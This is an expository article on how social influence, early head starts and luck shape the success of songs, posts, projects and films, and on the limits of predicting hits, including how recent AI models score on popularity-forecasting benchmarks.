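The first 100 people chose A about half the time, and the next 100 chose it a little less often. Later participants consistently preferred B, which overtook A on all seven questions. Over the whole run, the rigged counts barely changed the share of people who chose A on most questions. For example, 40.3% chose the less popular piece of music with the rigged counts and 40.7% without them. The difference was largest for the environmental ideas, where 35.5% chose A with the rigged counts and 31.0% without them.

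These results are the clearest evidence for self-correction, because B's full recovery was observed rather than projected. But the task made recovery easy, because both options were on the screen and people could compare them in seconds. Nobody can do that with a huge catalogue of songs.

### How long correction takes

A lead that eventually disappears can still last longer than the market does. A simple model, which comes from none of these studies, gives a sense of the time involved. Let q be the share of people who would choose A on their own, and x its share of the choices so far. The strength of influence, s, runs from 0 (none) to 1 (pure imitation). The next person chooses A with probability

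(1 − s)q + sx

Each newcomer behaves as if copying a randomly chosen earlier person with probability s and otherwise following their own taste. In Van de Rijt's example, q = 0.15, x = 0.95 and s = 0.5, which gives 0.55.

The next person's probability differs from the present share by (1 − s)(q − x), so whenever s is below 1 the share moves towards q on average. But one more person can move the average of n people by only about 1/n of that difference. The gap between x and q therefore shrinks in proportion to

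1 / n^(1 − s)

where n is the total number of people who have chosen. Influence doesn't change where the share ends up in this model, only how long it takes to get there. The next table shows how many times larger the total has to grow before the gap halves, and before B overtakes A in van de Rijt's example.

| Strength of influence, s | Growth needed to halve the gap | Growth needed for B to overtake A |
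|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | 2.3 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 5.2 times |
| 0.8 | 32 times | 62 times |
| 0.9 | 1,024 times | about 3,900 times |
| 1 | never | never |

With s = 0.8 and a first group of 100 people, B needs a total of about 6,200 people to catch up. With s = 0.9, it needs almost 400,000. At s = 1, the model becomes the Pólya urn with its two identical songs. Nothing then pulls the share back towards q, so the share can settle anywhere.

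Influence in van de Rijt's experiment was weak by this standard. His first 100 participants chose A about half the time, although A's displayed share was between 73% and 93%. This corresponds to s of roughly 0.3, at which B should overtake A after fewer than a thousand people. His 3,457 participants were more than enough for that, but would have been far too few at s = 0.8.

In the model, when s = 0.8, differences between worlds would fade slowly as the market grew. Hundredfold growth would cut sampling noise to a tenth, but it would cut a gap that arose from early choices only to about 40% of its original size. A forecaster who predicted this market from quality alone would therefore be wrong about next year, even though the market would match the prediction in the distant future.

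Many products sell for only a short time. If most of a novel's sales come within a few months of publication, a correction that needs another hundred thousand readers will come too late to help the author. Van de Rijt himself notes that a temporary distortion can last long enough for someone to profit from it.

### When the worse option can stay ahead

In the model above, support for A rises in a straight line as A becomes more popular, so a worse option can't stay ahead as long as s is below 1. Lasting lock-in requires a curve with a different shape. Gelastopoulos and colleagues, including van de Rijt, drew influence curves, which plot the chance that the next person chooses A against A's share so far. A gains share where that chance is higher than its current share and loses share where it is lower. They proved that a less appealing option can keep a majority only if the chance of choosing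 it is higher than its share at some point above one half.

Lock-in can occur when feedback becomes very strong once one option is far ahead. Suppose that people would choose A 40% of the time if the two options were equally popular. On the S-shaped curve that economists and sociologists often use, lock-in becomes possible only when influence is so strong that about 93% of people would choose A if everyone before them had chosen it, and about 3% would if nobody had. Nearly everyone then chooses the winner. This is plausible for technologies that become more useful as more people adopt them, because people who choose the unpopular one lose that benefit, but it is less plausible for products like wallpaper.

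The other way needs much less influence. It can happen if people care about which option is ahead but pay little attention to the size of the lead. The chance that someone chooses A then jumps when A's share passes 50%. Gelastopoulos and colleagues call the size of this jump the marginal majority effect, M, and compare it with d, the difference between the two options' chances when they are equally popular. In the same example, A's chance is 40% and B's is 60%, so d is 20 percentage points. A's 40% is the midpoint of the jump, so if M is 30 points, A's chance just after it takes the lead is 40% + 15% = 55%, and its share can settle at about that level. If M is only 10 points, A's chance is 45%, and A loses its lead. Lock-in is therefore possible whenever M is greater than d.

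To test this, the researchers reanalysed van de Rijt's seven choices, the political statements of Macy and colleagues, and the 30 quiz questions. The less appealing option finished ahead in at least one world in 27 of the 28 cases where M was greater than d, but in only 5 of the other 29. The result also explains why the earlier studies had conflicting results. In Macy and colleagues' design, a narrow lead had as much effect as a wide one. In van de Rijt's experiment, the questions with large jumps happened to be those on which people had a clearer preference.

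The score of 27 out of 28 probably overstates the prediction's accuracy, because a worse option can also finish ahead by luck. If 45% of people would choose A on their own and nobody influences anyone, A still wins at least one of ten worlds of 100 people about three quarters of the time. Such lucky wins are more common in close contests, where M is also more likely to exceed d, so the two would be correlated to some extent even without lock-in. The researchers acknowledge that some of these majorities might have reversed if the trials had gone on.

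Mistakes last longest on hard questions. In the quiz experiment reported in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* (Frey and van de Rijt, 2021), groups eventually corrected early mistakes on easy questions. On difficult ones, wrong majorities showed no tendency to shrink, even after 100 people had answered, according to the European University Institute's summary, *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative*. In the laboratory sessions, people who could see earlier answers were individually more accurate than people who couldn't, yet their majorities were wrong more often. The paper's appendix compares the two conditions on 25 questions. Independent groups got more of them right in every session except one, which was a tie, and led by one to seven questions in the first four sessions.

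A wrong answer isn't quite a low-quality product in the sense used for songs, because most people might choose it on their own. A lasting wrong majority would then reflect what they think. The quiz results still narrow van de Rijt's earlier conclusion. People correct the crowd when they can tell for themselves that it is wrong, and they often can't when a question is difficult or two songs are equally pleasant.

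### When people never see the better option

Van de Rijt thinks the main cause of lock-in is restricted access rather than imitation. He tested this with another 550 people, who got the same rigged start but didn't always see both options. For each newcomer, the software picked two earlier participants at random and showed the options they had chosen. The newcomer made a decision only if those options differed. If they were the same, the software recorded that option as the newcomer's choice.

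A little algebra shows how much easier this makes it for A to stay ahead. Let A's share be x, and let p be the chance that a person who sees both options chooses A. Two earlier participants both chose A with probability x², and they chose differently with probability 2x(1 − x). The next recorded choice is therefore A with probability

x² + 2x(1 − x)p

which is greater than x whenever p is greater than one half. When everyone can see both options, A needs 93% of people to choose it in order to keep a 93% share. Here it needs just over half of the few who get a choice.

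A passed this mark on two of the seven questions. It won 55.1% of real decisions on the environmental ideas and 53.6% on the film-star candidates, compared with 31.0% and 39.6% among people who saw no counts. Van de Rijt counts both as lock-in. The second is doubtful, because an even split could easily produce 53.6% of 550 decisions by chance. But people in the ordinary condition had the same false counts and abandoned A on both questions, which suggests that access explains the difference.

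The ten-song experiment mentioned earlier also supports this. In *Songs of a Future Past*, Antenore, Panconesi and Terolli gave Italian and Albanian students €1.98 to buy two songs from the American charts of 1968. The students took almost 17 minutes on average. Star ratings and download counts didn't affect which songs they bought, but a scrolling list that showed only the top three songs at first did. This is good evidence that position can influence people who ignore popularity. It is little help in judging whether a false lead would last, because the researchers based the stars and counts on an earlier group's real preferences.

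Outside the laboratory, popular things get more exposure. Newspapers cover famous people, textbooks cite famous scientists, and shops give their limited shelf space to products that sell. People's good judgement can't help a better product recover if hardly anyone comes across it. This may be why the songs' popularity corrected itself less in experiment 2, where people had to scroll past the popular songs to reach the others, than in experiment 1. Krumme and colleagues' finding that the counts influenced only what people tried also fits this explanation.

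### Head starts on real websites

Researchers have also given small advantages at random on working websites, where users didn't know they were in an experiment. The largest early test used a news site where people vote comments up or down. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, gave some new comments one up-vote and others one down-vote, and left the rest alone. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News. Users viewed the comments more than 10 million times and rated them 308,515 times (UPI, 2013).

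A single undeserved up-vote raised the likelihood of positive ratings by 32% and a comment's final rating by 25% on average. Undeserved down-votes had no lasting effect because users corrected them. The down-votes attracted more down-votes, but also more up-votes from users who seemed to think the comment had been treated unfairly. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes the net effect as slightly positive and not statistically significant.

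The pattern was different on Reddit, a much larger site that uses votes to decide what people see first. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, wrote a program that voted on new posts at random and checked their scores four days later. An up-vote raised the final score by 11% on average and made a post about 25% more likely to reach 2,000 points. A down-vote lowered the final score by 5%, so users didn't fully correct for it. Ranking may explain the difference. Glenski and Weninger say the site in the earlier experiment ordered comments by time. On Reddit, a down-vote can keep people who might have up-voted a post from seeing it.

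Their results for comments are harder to trust than their results for posts. They report that a down-vote cut a comment's final score by 37% and that an up-vote made no significant difference. The program was equally likely to vote up, vote down or do nothing, yet the three groups in the analysis contain 35,704, 31,830 and 28,952 comments. Chance would almost never produce such unequal groups, so the researchers probably lost more data from some groups than from others. The groups of posts are about equal in size.

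An early success can also change the person who receives it. In *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, Restivo and van de Rijt (2012) randomly selected some of Wikipedia's most productive 1% of contributors and gave them "barnstars", awards that editors use to thank one another. The recipients became six times more likely to receive further barnstars from other people. They also did 60% more editing than the comparison group, so some of the later awards may have been recognition for the extra work. Similarly, an author whose first book sells well may write more or better books, and a researcher could not tell from sales figures alone whether later sales came from this or from readers following one another.

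Van de Rijt, Kang, Restivo and Patil brought several of these experiments together in 2014. In one, they added a dozen signatures to 100 of 200 new petitions on the website Change.org. Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues, who later replicated the experiment, describe the original effect on signing as not statistically significant, perhaps because the petitions were too few and too varied. Their replication used 400 similar petitions and a wider range of added signatures. Adding more signatures led to more signing, but the effect was small.

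The effects were larger on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, where the team chose 200 projects and donated to half of them. The science writer Ed Yong reported in *On Privilege and Luck, or Why Success Breeds Success* (2014) that 70% of the projects that received a donation went on to attract more money, compared with 39% of the rest. When the team then varied the number of donations, 32% of the projects that received none went on to attract funding, compared with 74% of those that received one donation and 87% of those that received four. Most of the benefit came from the first donation. "It's the initial boost that matters," Kang said in *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014), a press release from University College London.

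These results are compatible with self-correction, and van de Rijt later used them to argue for it. A random donation clearly helps a project, but a project with four early donations doesn't keep widening its lead over a project with one. He also points out that the donations made no detectable difference to how many projects reached their funding goal. The goal matters because a Kickstarter project that falls short of it gets none of the money. But with only a few hundred projects, the team could have missed a modest effect.

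## How much of success can be predicted?

Experiments with head starts and rerun markets show that chance affects success, but not how much of the difference between hits and flops it accounts for. A publisher would run the business differently if luck explained nine tenths of the differences in sales rather than one tenth. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, tried to estimate this share for predictions made before release.

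### What R² measures

Martin and colleagues scored forecasts by R², which compares their errors with those of someone who predicts the average for every product:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared forecast errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

A perfect forecast scores 1, and one that does no better than predicting the average every time scores 0. The score uses squared errors, which gives large errors much more weight. Missing one album's sales by 100,000 copies counts as much as missing a hundred albums' sales by 10,000 each.

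If equally good products sell in different quantities, even a forecaster who knows everything about them will make mistakes. Martin and colleagues divide the causes of success into "skill" and "luck". Skill in their sense covers every stable attribute that affects success, including the maker's existing audience, so it is broader than quality as Music Lab measured it. Luck is everything else. The best possible forecast for a product is the average success of all products with the same skill, and the differences among those products are the error that remains. If F is the share of the total variance (the average squared distance from the mean) that this error makes up, then

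F = (average variance among products of equal skill) / (total variance) = 1 − R²

Take a label that releases two types of album in equal numbers. Ordinary albums sell 10,000 copies on average, with a standard deviation (roughly the typical distance from the average) of 10,000. Better albums sell 30,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 20,000. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, so in thousands of copies:

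- The overall average is 20, and each type's average is 10 away from it. The variance between the types is 10² = 100.
- The variance within the types is the average of 10² and 20², which is (100 + 400) / 2 = 250.
- The total variance is 100 + 250 = 350.

F is therefore 250/350, or 0.71, and R² is 100/350, or 0.29. This R² is the predictability ceiling for someone who knows only each album's type before release, however good their model. It is low partly because the better albums vary so much. If their standard deviation were also 10,000, the ceiling would be 100/200, or 0.50.

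### Predicting retweets

Martin and colleagues tested real forecasts on Twitter, because few markets offer as much data. They collected 852 million tweets that about 51 million people had posted in February 2015, all with links to one of 100 popular English-language websites, and counted retweets until the end of March. Their models learned from the first three weeks of tweets and then predicted how many retweets each tweet from the last week would get. Fewer than 3% of tweets got ten or more. The best type of model gave these results:

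| What the model knew | R² |
|---|---|
| The tweet's website, subject, topic and time | close to 0 |
| The same, plus how many retweets the link had got before | below 0.05 |
| The poster's followers, accounts followed, number of tweets and account age | almost 0.2 |
| The same, plus the poster's average retweets in the past | 0.42 |
| The same, for the 183 million tweets with complete information | 0.48 |

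A model that used only the poster's average number of retweets over their previous 200 tweets predicted retweets almost as well as one that used all the available information. It was much easier to predict who would get retweets than which of their tweets would.

Past success isn't the same as quality, since a person with a million followers will get retweets for almost anything and may owe some of those followers to earlier luck. A publisher considering a first novel has no such record. The poor result for content is limited evidence about quality, because the researchers' models included the subject of a linked article but not whether it was well written. The link's own history is better evidence because it reflects how people had responded to the same article or video, but it still explained less than 5% of the variance.

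### Simulations with perfect information

A model that explains 48% of the variance may be as accurate as any model can be, or it may lack information that would explain more. To see what a perfect forecaster could do, Martin and colleagues simulated a Twitter-like network of 7 million users, a few of whom had enormous followings. One user posts something, each follower passes it on with a fixed probability, and their followers may do the same, until nobody new shares it. The researchers call this chain a cascade. They measure how well a product spreads by R₀, the reproduction number used in epidemiology. With an R₀ of 0.2, every ten people who share the product bring in two more on average, so most cascades soon die out.

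The researchers combined 10,000 starting users with 800 values of R₀ and ran each combination 1,000 times, for a total of eight billion cascades. Runs with the same user and R₀ can differ only by chance, like the separate worlds of Music Lab. The ceiling is therefore 1 minus the ratio of the average variance among such runs to the total variance.

When every product had the same R₀, either 0.2 or 0.3, the ceiling was 0.93. These values produced cascades of about the same average size as those on the real Twitter. Since the products were identical, the forecaster got this score entirely from knowing who had posted them. When R₀ varied among products, with an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 15% of that average, the ceiling fell to 0.60.

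This is surprising because variety creates differences that the forecaster can explain. But it also creates some more infectious products, whose cascades are larger and much less predictable, like those of the better albums in the example above. In the simplest model of this kind, where all users have similar followings, cascade size has a mean of 1/(1 − R₀) and a variance of R₀/(1 − R₀)³. Raising R₀ from 0.2 to 0.8 multiplies the mean by four, from 1.25 to 5, but the variance by 256, from about 0.4 to 100.

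But in that simplest model, varying R₀ by only 15% around 0.2 would hardly matter. The drop to 0.60 probably depends on the few users with enormous followings, who can make a cascade huge if it happens to reach them.

Martin and colleagues also tried giving the forecaster imprecise estimates of R₀. When the true value was 0.3, R² fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 as the typical error in the estimates rose from 20% to 30%. This result is harder to interpret because all the products in that test had the same R₀, and a forecaster who knew this could have ignored the estimates.

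The researchers conclude that realistic ceilings are probably not far above the 0.48 they reached. The simulations don't establish this, because the researchers chose the 15% figure without measuring how much real tweets vary. With less variety the ceiling would be closer to 0.93, and with more it would be below 0.60. The simulations do show that perfect information about a product and its maker can still leave a large part of success unexplained.

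### Right on average and wrong about single cases

Forecasts can be reliable for groups of products but poor for any one of them. *Everyone's an Influencer* (Bakshy, Hofman and colleagues, 2011) followed 74 million posts with links by 1.6 million Twitter users in the autumn of 2009. The average cascade had 1.14 members, including the original poster, so most posts did not spread at all. The researchers used each user's followers and results in the first month to predict how far that user's links would spread in the second. Their model explained only about a third of the variance in individual results (R² of 0.34). But according to Martin and colleagues, its predictions matched the results almost perfectly on average (R² of 0.98).

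This agreement on average is called calibration. In the album example, a forecaster who predicts sales of 10,000 for every ordinary album and 30,000 for every better one is perfectly calibrated, although the R² for single albums is only 0.29.

Forecasts like these are more useful to a company with many products than to an author with one book, because the company can spread its risk. One of the better albums sells 30,000 copies, give or take 20,000, which is an error of 67%. A hundred of them sell 3 million in total, give or take 200,000, or 7%, as long as one album's luck doesn't affect another's. Bakshy and colleagues similarly advised companies to pay many people to spread a message instead of relying on a few stars. They found that under many plausible assumptions about costs, people with average or below-average influence gave the best value.

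Martin and colleagues took the gap between 0.98 and 0.34 as a sign that at least part of the error is due to chance and that no model could remove that part. Good calibration is weak evidence for this. A forecaster who can't tell the two types of album apart, and so predicts 20,000 for every album, is also right on average. Their R² is 0, but they could raise it to 0.29 by learning to recognise the types. Calibration shows that a forecaster isn't systematically too high or too low, but much better information could still exist.

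### Forecasts after the first responses

Forecasts that use early responses often look far more accurate. In *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014) studied 150,572 photos that people and organisations posted on Facebook in June 2013 and that others shared at least five times. Their model used data up to the fifth share to predict whether a photo would reach ten. About half of the photos did, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time, while the model was right 79.5% of the time. It was almost as accurate (78.0%) when it used only the speed of the first views and shares, but much less accurate (55.8%) when it used only information about the photo and its caption.

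The forecasts improved slightly as a photo spread, even though the model then had to predict further ahead. The model predicted more accurately whether a photo with 25 shares would reach 50 than whether one with five would reach ten.

However, predicting that a photo will double its shares is a modest achievement. About half of the photos that reached a given size went on to double it. If this held at every size, only about one in a thousand photos with ten shares would reach 10,000. Correctly predicting that a photo will reach ten shares therefore gives very little information about whether it will be a hit. Cheng and colleagues also found that the early shares were less useful for distinguishing between very large cascades than between moderately large ones.

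They then compared separate uploads of the same photo, for 983 photos. Uploads of the same photo spread very unequally, with an average Gini coefficient of 0.79. Yet given the early spread of ten uploads of one photo, the model picked the one that would spread furthest 49.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. They present this as a version of the Music Lab experiment in which outcomes vary widely but are still predictable. But the uploads differed in potential audience as well as luck. In their sample, the typical organisation or celebrity page had about 74,000 followers, and the typical person had about 1,000 friends and followers.

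Shulman, Sharma and Cosley (2016), in *Predictability of Popularity*, ran similar tests with songs on Last.fm, books on Goodreads, photos on Flickr and links on Twitter. Their models used data on the first five people to adopt an item, for example by rating a book, to predict whether it would end up in the more popular half of items with at least five adopters. The highest accuracy was 83%, on Twitter. On all four sites, the speed of the first five adoptions predicted success better than all the other data on the adopters and their networks combined. Models that relied on speed also worked fairly well on sites other than the one they were trained on.

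When Shulman and colleagues then compared only items that had gained the same number of adopters in the same time, accuracy fell below 65% on every site. So their models showed that items with a fast start usually go far, but not why some items start fast. People may adopt an item quickly because it is good, or because the site promotes whatever is already popular. Martin and colleagues similarly distinguish forecasts made before release, which amount to "X will succeed because it has certain properties", from forecasts based on early responses, which amount to "X will succeed tomorrow because it is succeeding today". A maker can use only the first kind while creating the product.

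Some forecasts fall between the two. Searches and tweets about a film before it opens can help predict its box-office revenue, as Shulman and colleagues note, but these are already responses to the trailer and the advertising. A photo or song by someone unknown has no such publicity, so there are no early responses to measure.

None of these percentages can be compared with an R² of 0.48. In *Prediction and explanation in social systems*, Hofman, Sharma and Watts (2017) reanalysed the Twitter data from 2015 with one simple model, varying only the task, the measure of accuracy and the tweets they included. Depending on the combination, they could have called the predictions "extremely accurate" or reported that 60% of the variance was unexplained.

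### Why social influence makes late forecasts easier

Early responses are useful partly because they influence later ones. The Pólya urn, with its two identical songs, shows how large this effect can be. Before anyone has downloaded a song, the ceiling is 0. After n downloads, the best forecast of a song's final share is its current share, and a short calculation gives the ceiling in a large market as

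n / (n + 2)

It is already 0.5 after two downloads. The next table compares two markets of 1,000 people, an urn market and one where people ignore each other and choose by tossing coins. The errors are standard deviations, in percentage points of market share.

| Downloads seen so far | Ceiling with copying | Typical error with copying | Ceiling without copying | Typical error without copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
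| 0 | 0 | 29 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 12 | 0.01 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 4 | 0.10 | 1.5 |

Social influence makes early forecasts of success harder and late ones easier. If 1,000 people copy one another's choices, a forecaster who has seen the first hundred downloads knows most of what will decide the result. If each person instead chooses by tossing a coin, those downloads don't help predict what the other 900 people will do.

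The market with copying is still harder to predict at every stage. After a hundred downloads, a forecaster there misses by about 4 points, while a forecaster in the coin-tossing market misses by only 1.6 before seeing any downloads. R² doesn't show this difference because it measures errors relative to how much the outcomes vary. Real songs also differ in quality, and early downloads help a forecaster judge that whether or not people copy one another.

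Colbaugh, Glass and Ormerod (2009), in *Predictability and Prediction for an Experimental Cultural Market*, looked for this effect in the Music Lab data. They used the ten influence worlds that listed songs in order of popularity, including the two with older listeners. In each world, they found the point at which the mean number of downloads per song reached 1.1 times the median, which suggested that a few songs were pulling ahead. They then predicted that the song leading at that point would be the eventual winner. This point came after about 5% of the downloads, and they report that the prediction was correct in 90% of the worlds.

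A companion paper reports less impressive results for almost the same rule, world by world. Ormerod and Glass (2009), in *Predictability in an 'Unpredictable' Artificial Cultural Market*, found that a sole early leader won in four of the eight worlds of experiment 2. Their table shows the eventual winner tied for first place in three others, though their text puts one of these songs third. With the older listeners, the rule was right in one world and picked the runner-up in the other. Five outright successes in ten worlds is still far better than choosing one of 48 songs at random, and the rule used only about 50 downloads. In the worlds of experiment 1, where influence was weaker, the rule never singled out the winner, and it also failed among people choosing independently. One would expect this pattern if early leads predict success because people follow them.

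Colbaugh and colleagues then predicted the final market shares of the top five songs in each of the ten worlds. The songs' popularity among independent listeners explained less than 50% of the variance, while their shares after the first 15% of downloads explained about 80%. This comparison favours the later forecast, because the final share includes those early downloads. The test covered only songs that finished in the top five, and a forecaster would not have known in advance which songs those were.

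A forecast of a running total can look accurate even if it predicts little about future growth. *Predictability of Complex Systems*, a review by Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025), describes how Penner and others tested predictions of scientists' h-index, a score based on papers and citations that can rise but never fall. The usual models had an R² above 0.75. They scored about as well when Penner's team replaced the real growth of the index with random growth, because a scientist's future total includes everything achieved so far. The models did far worse at predicting only the increase. A fair test of early responses would likewise measure how well they predict future sales, excluding those the forecaster has already seen.

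### Does the unexplained part come from luck?

Once Martin and colleagues' best model included the poster's past success, adding other information hardly improved it. They inferred that much of the remaining variation was random, though they accepted that better data or models might explain more of it. A model's score on new data gives only a lower bound on how predictable success is.

Yan and Rahal (2024) argue in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* that researchers can never know whether their predictions are as accurate as possible. To know this, they would need to have measured everything relevant, turned it into the right variables and found the exact relationship between those variables and the outcome. Any statement about how predictable something is therefore holds only for a particular set of information.

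In the album example, suppose that half of the better albums win the support of a large radio station and sell 45,000 copies on average, while the other half sell 15,000. The station's choices then account for 225 of the 400 units of variance among the better albums. Someone who knew both the albums' types and the station's choices would have a ceiling of 0.61 instead of 0.29, because much of the variation that had looked like luck came from those choices. A well-informed label could use this information if the station decided before release, but not if it waited to see which albums sold.

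The Twitter models lacked information of this kind. They included the number of followers a poster had, but not whether any of those followers had a huge audience of their own. In the simulations, such people probably made a large difference.

Poor predictions from many different models are stronger evidence of a limit than poor predictions from one. Xu and colleagues describe the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams received data on more than 4,000 American families from a child's birth to age nine and tried to predict six outcomes at age 15. The best R² was 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades, and at most 0.06 for the other four outcomes, which included eviction and a parent's losing a job. The teams' models also made similar errors. These results are good evidence that another model would not have done much better with the same data, but they can't show whether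 uncollected information, such as an illness at age 12, would have helped.

A low R² can also come from a few enormous hits. Suppose 999 albums sell between 0 and 20,000 copies each and one sells 10 million. A forecaster who predicts the 999 exactly but expects the hit to sell 20,000 has an R² of about 0.001. Another who predicts the hit exactly and expects every other album to sell 10,000 scores above 0.99. The first forecast is still the better one for someone who wants to know about albums in general, while the second is better for estimating the label's income.

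Martin and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity and note that other measures, or a different task such as naming the most popular items, might give different limits. But giant hits are probably not the main reason their models stopped improving. In their reanalysis, Hofman and colleagues used the logarithm of the number of retweets, which greatly reduces the weight of the largest cascades, and about 60% of the variance in the full data was still unexplained.

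The simulations have no missing data, because the researchers know everything about the world they built. But the resulting ceiling on prediction applies only to that world. Martin and colleagues list several things they left out of it, including close-knit groups of friends, people's limited attention, and the tendency of some people to share a thing only after several friends have. It also had no charts or visible counts, so nobody could follow the crowd as visitors to Music Lab did. Adding a chart that promotes the leaders would probably lower the ceiling, because early accidents would have more effect.

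In other simulations, how predictable an epidemic's final size was depended on the shape of the network and how infectious the disease was. Holme and Takaguchi, whose work Xu and colleagues summarise, stopped simulated epidemics at successive moments and continued each one 1,000 times from the same point to see how much the final sizes differed. Uncertainty lasted longest for moderately infectious diseases, because the others either died out early or soon reached almost everyone.

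Rerunning a market with real people, as in Music Lab, avoids both problems and provides the best evidence that part of success is unpredictable before release, even with complete information about the product. But it doesn't measure how much of success is unpredictable in the book trade or on Twitter, where nobody can rerun the market.

### Newer ways to estimate the ceiling

Some researchers try to estimate the maximum possible accuracy of predictions directly from ordinary data. *Predictability Analysis of Regression Problems via Conditional Entropy Estimations* offers a method for estimating the highest achievable R².

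This 2024 paper uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory, to estimate how uncertain an outcome remains once certain features are known. It then calculates the smallest average squared error compatible with that uncertainty. The calculation assumes that errors follow a bell curve, but errors in predicting hits don't, because a few of them are enormous. For a given entropy, a bell curve has the smallest possible variance, so in such markets the method would tend to set the ceiling on predictability too high.

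The maximum possible accuracy also depends on how precisely one defines the outcome. Song and others estimated from phone records that a perfect model could predict people's locations about 93% of the time, but Xu and colleagues report that predictions become markedly less accurate when the locations are more precise. Similarly, predicting whether an album will sell more than the median is easier than predicting how many copies it will sell. The review concludes that the field still has no unified way of measuring predictability.

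Different methods of estimating the limit on prediction can give very different results for the same task. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) examines models that identify the emotions in short texts, where people themselves often disagree about the right answer. It measures how close a model has come to the limit on a scale where 1 means the model has reached it. For the same error, this measure ranged from 0.38 to 1.03 depending on how the researchers estimated the limit, so the model could appear to have plenty of room for improvement or none. The paper's only firm conclusion is that about a third of the error would remain however much models improved. Predicting emotion labels is different from predicting sales, but the result is a good reason to distrust any single estimate of the limit.

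*Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* (2026) addresses popularity more directly. The researchers tried to predict which sentences in English-language web documents would attract the most readers, counting the top 15% as successes. To estimate the ceiling, they divided the readers into two halves and used one half's choices to predict the other's. AI models achieved about 60% of the improvement that this ceiling allowed. But the ceiling depends on other readers' responses to the same sentences, which an author or editor can't know before publication. For someone who has only the text, the ceiling lies between the best model's score and the one based on other readers, but the researchers could not determine where.

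## Are AI models better at picking hits?

A better forecaster can get closer to the predictability ceiling but can't exceed it. The models that Martin and colleagues used on Twitter couldn't measure how well a linked article was written. Large language models can read the article, so they might detect some of the quality that those models missed.

Researchers have tested recent AI systems on several kinds of product. *Predicting Movie Hits Before They Happen with LLMs* (Agah, Kim and colleagues, 2025) ranked new films for the cable company Comcast. *ECP-Bench* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a project led by Sony, tested several models with multiple-choice questions about films, games and songs. *MIRAI* (Li and Jacobson, 2026) predicted how many citations scientific papers would receive. Two other studies used early audience responses. *Early Multimodal Prediction of Cross-Lingual Meme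 Virality on Reddit* (Dogan, Dethlefs and Chakraborty, 2025) followed 46,578 memes, and *Prediction of Spotify Chart Success Using Audio and Streaming Features* (Cabansag and Ntegeka, 2025) used a year of Spotify's American charts.

| Study | Outcome | Moment | Information used | Baseline | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agah and colleagues | The most popular film in a list of new ones | Before release | Genre, synopsis, cast, crew, awards | BERT, an older text model | Right 28% more often than BERT |
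| Kim and colleagues | A film's commercial outcome, from four options | Around release | Other facts about the film | 25% for guessing | 31% (GPT-5.5), 35% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Li and Jacobson | Order of papers by citations after two years | On publication | Title, abstract, date | Rank correlation of 0.34 (GPT-4o) | Rank correlation of 0.58 |
| Dogan and colleagues | Whether a meme goes viral | After 30 minutes | Content, author, community, first responses | About 0.05 for guessing | 0.43 |
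| Dogan and colleagues | The same | After 7 hours | The same, with more responses | About 0.05 for guessing | 0.80 |
| Cabansag and Ntegeka | Chart success of songs already in the Top 200 | After early streams | Audio features, streams, past ranks | Simpler statistical models, which did worse | About 97% accuracy |

The meme score is roughly the share of flagged memes that really go viral, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds for flagging.

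### Forecasts before release

Comcast's films came out six to twelve months after the models' training data ended. BERT ranked them by how closely their descriptions resembled recent favourites, and picked the top film twice as often as a random ordering would. The best language model, a version of Meta's Llama, picked it about 2.6 times as often as chance. Agah and colleagues give only relative gains, but in a list of 20 films, a 2.6-fold gain would mean picking the top film about 13% of the time instead of 5%. That would help an editor decide what to put on the home screen, but most of the picks would still be wrong.

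The commercial models in Sony's test did little better than guessing. GPT-5.5 scored 31% on films, which could easily be luck because the test included only 114 of them. On the profitability of 972 games, GPT-5.5 scored 28% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 24%. But GPT-5.5 put a film's opening-weekend revenue in the right band 77% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 79% of the time. Opening-weekend revenue probably depends mostly on decisions the studio has already made, such as the budget and the number of cinemas, while revenue in the following weeks depends more on what the first audiences tell other people.

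Kim and colleagues then trained two much smaller models on questions from the benchmark, and these correctly predicted 63% and 67% of the films' commercial outcomes. This suggests that a model can learn a good deal about which films make money, although the team split the training and test items by title rather than by date, so the small models may have learned from other films of the same months. The film data also included ratings and reviews, which may have appeared in some questions. The small models' accuracy on song popularity fell from 52% for older songs to 22% for new ones, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

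Scientific papers look more predictable. The 5% of papers that Li and Jacobson's system ranked highest accounted for 37% of the total citation impact. Some of this comes from telling fields apart, because citation rates differ greatly between fields and the system's scores don't adjust for that. Human experts are also a weak standard of comparison. According to *Pre-review to Peer review* (2025), several language models' review scores matched papers' five-year citations about as well as human reviewers' scores did, or better.

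Li and Jacobson also used their system to choose among research ideas written by a language model. A different language model, GPT-5.4, preferred the ideas chosen by another language model in 62% of cases and those chosen by the citation predictor in 22%. Nobody has carried out the ideas, so this shows only that language models tend to make similar judgments about which ideas are good.

### Forecasts from early responses

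The meme study used a sound design, training models on posts up to mid-May 2025 and testing them on later ones. Models that used only a meme's content did poorly. After half an hour, the forecast depended mainly on who had posted the meme and in which community. Later, it depended increasingly on how quickly votes were arriving. Some of the improvement from 0.43 to 0.80 is automatic, because a meme's final score includes the votes from its first seven hours. The definition of "viral" also gave some weight to how fast a meme had risen, which the model's inputs partly captured.

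The 97% for songs is the highest score in the table but the weakest evidence that models can pick hits, because every song in the data had already reached the Top 200 and the model could see its streams and past chart positions. Cabansag and Ntegeka report that audio features alone had some predictive power. This fits earlier research described in *Predicting Music Track Popularity by Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025), in which Spotify's audio measurements had a modest effect on how often people streamed a song.

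### Hits the model already knew

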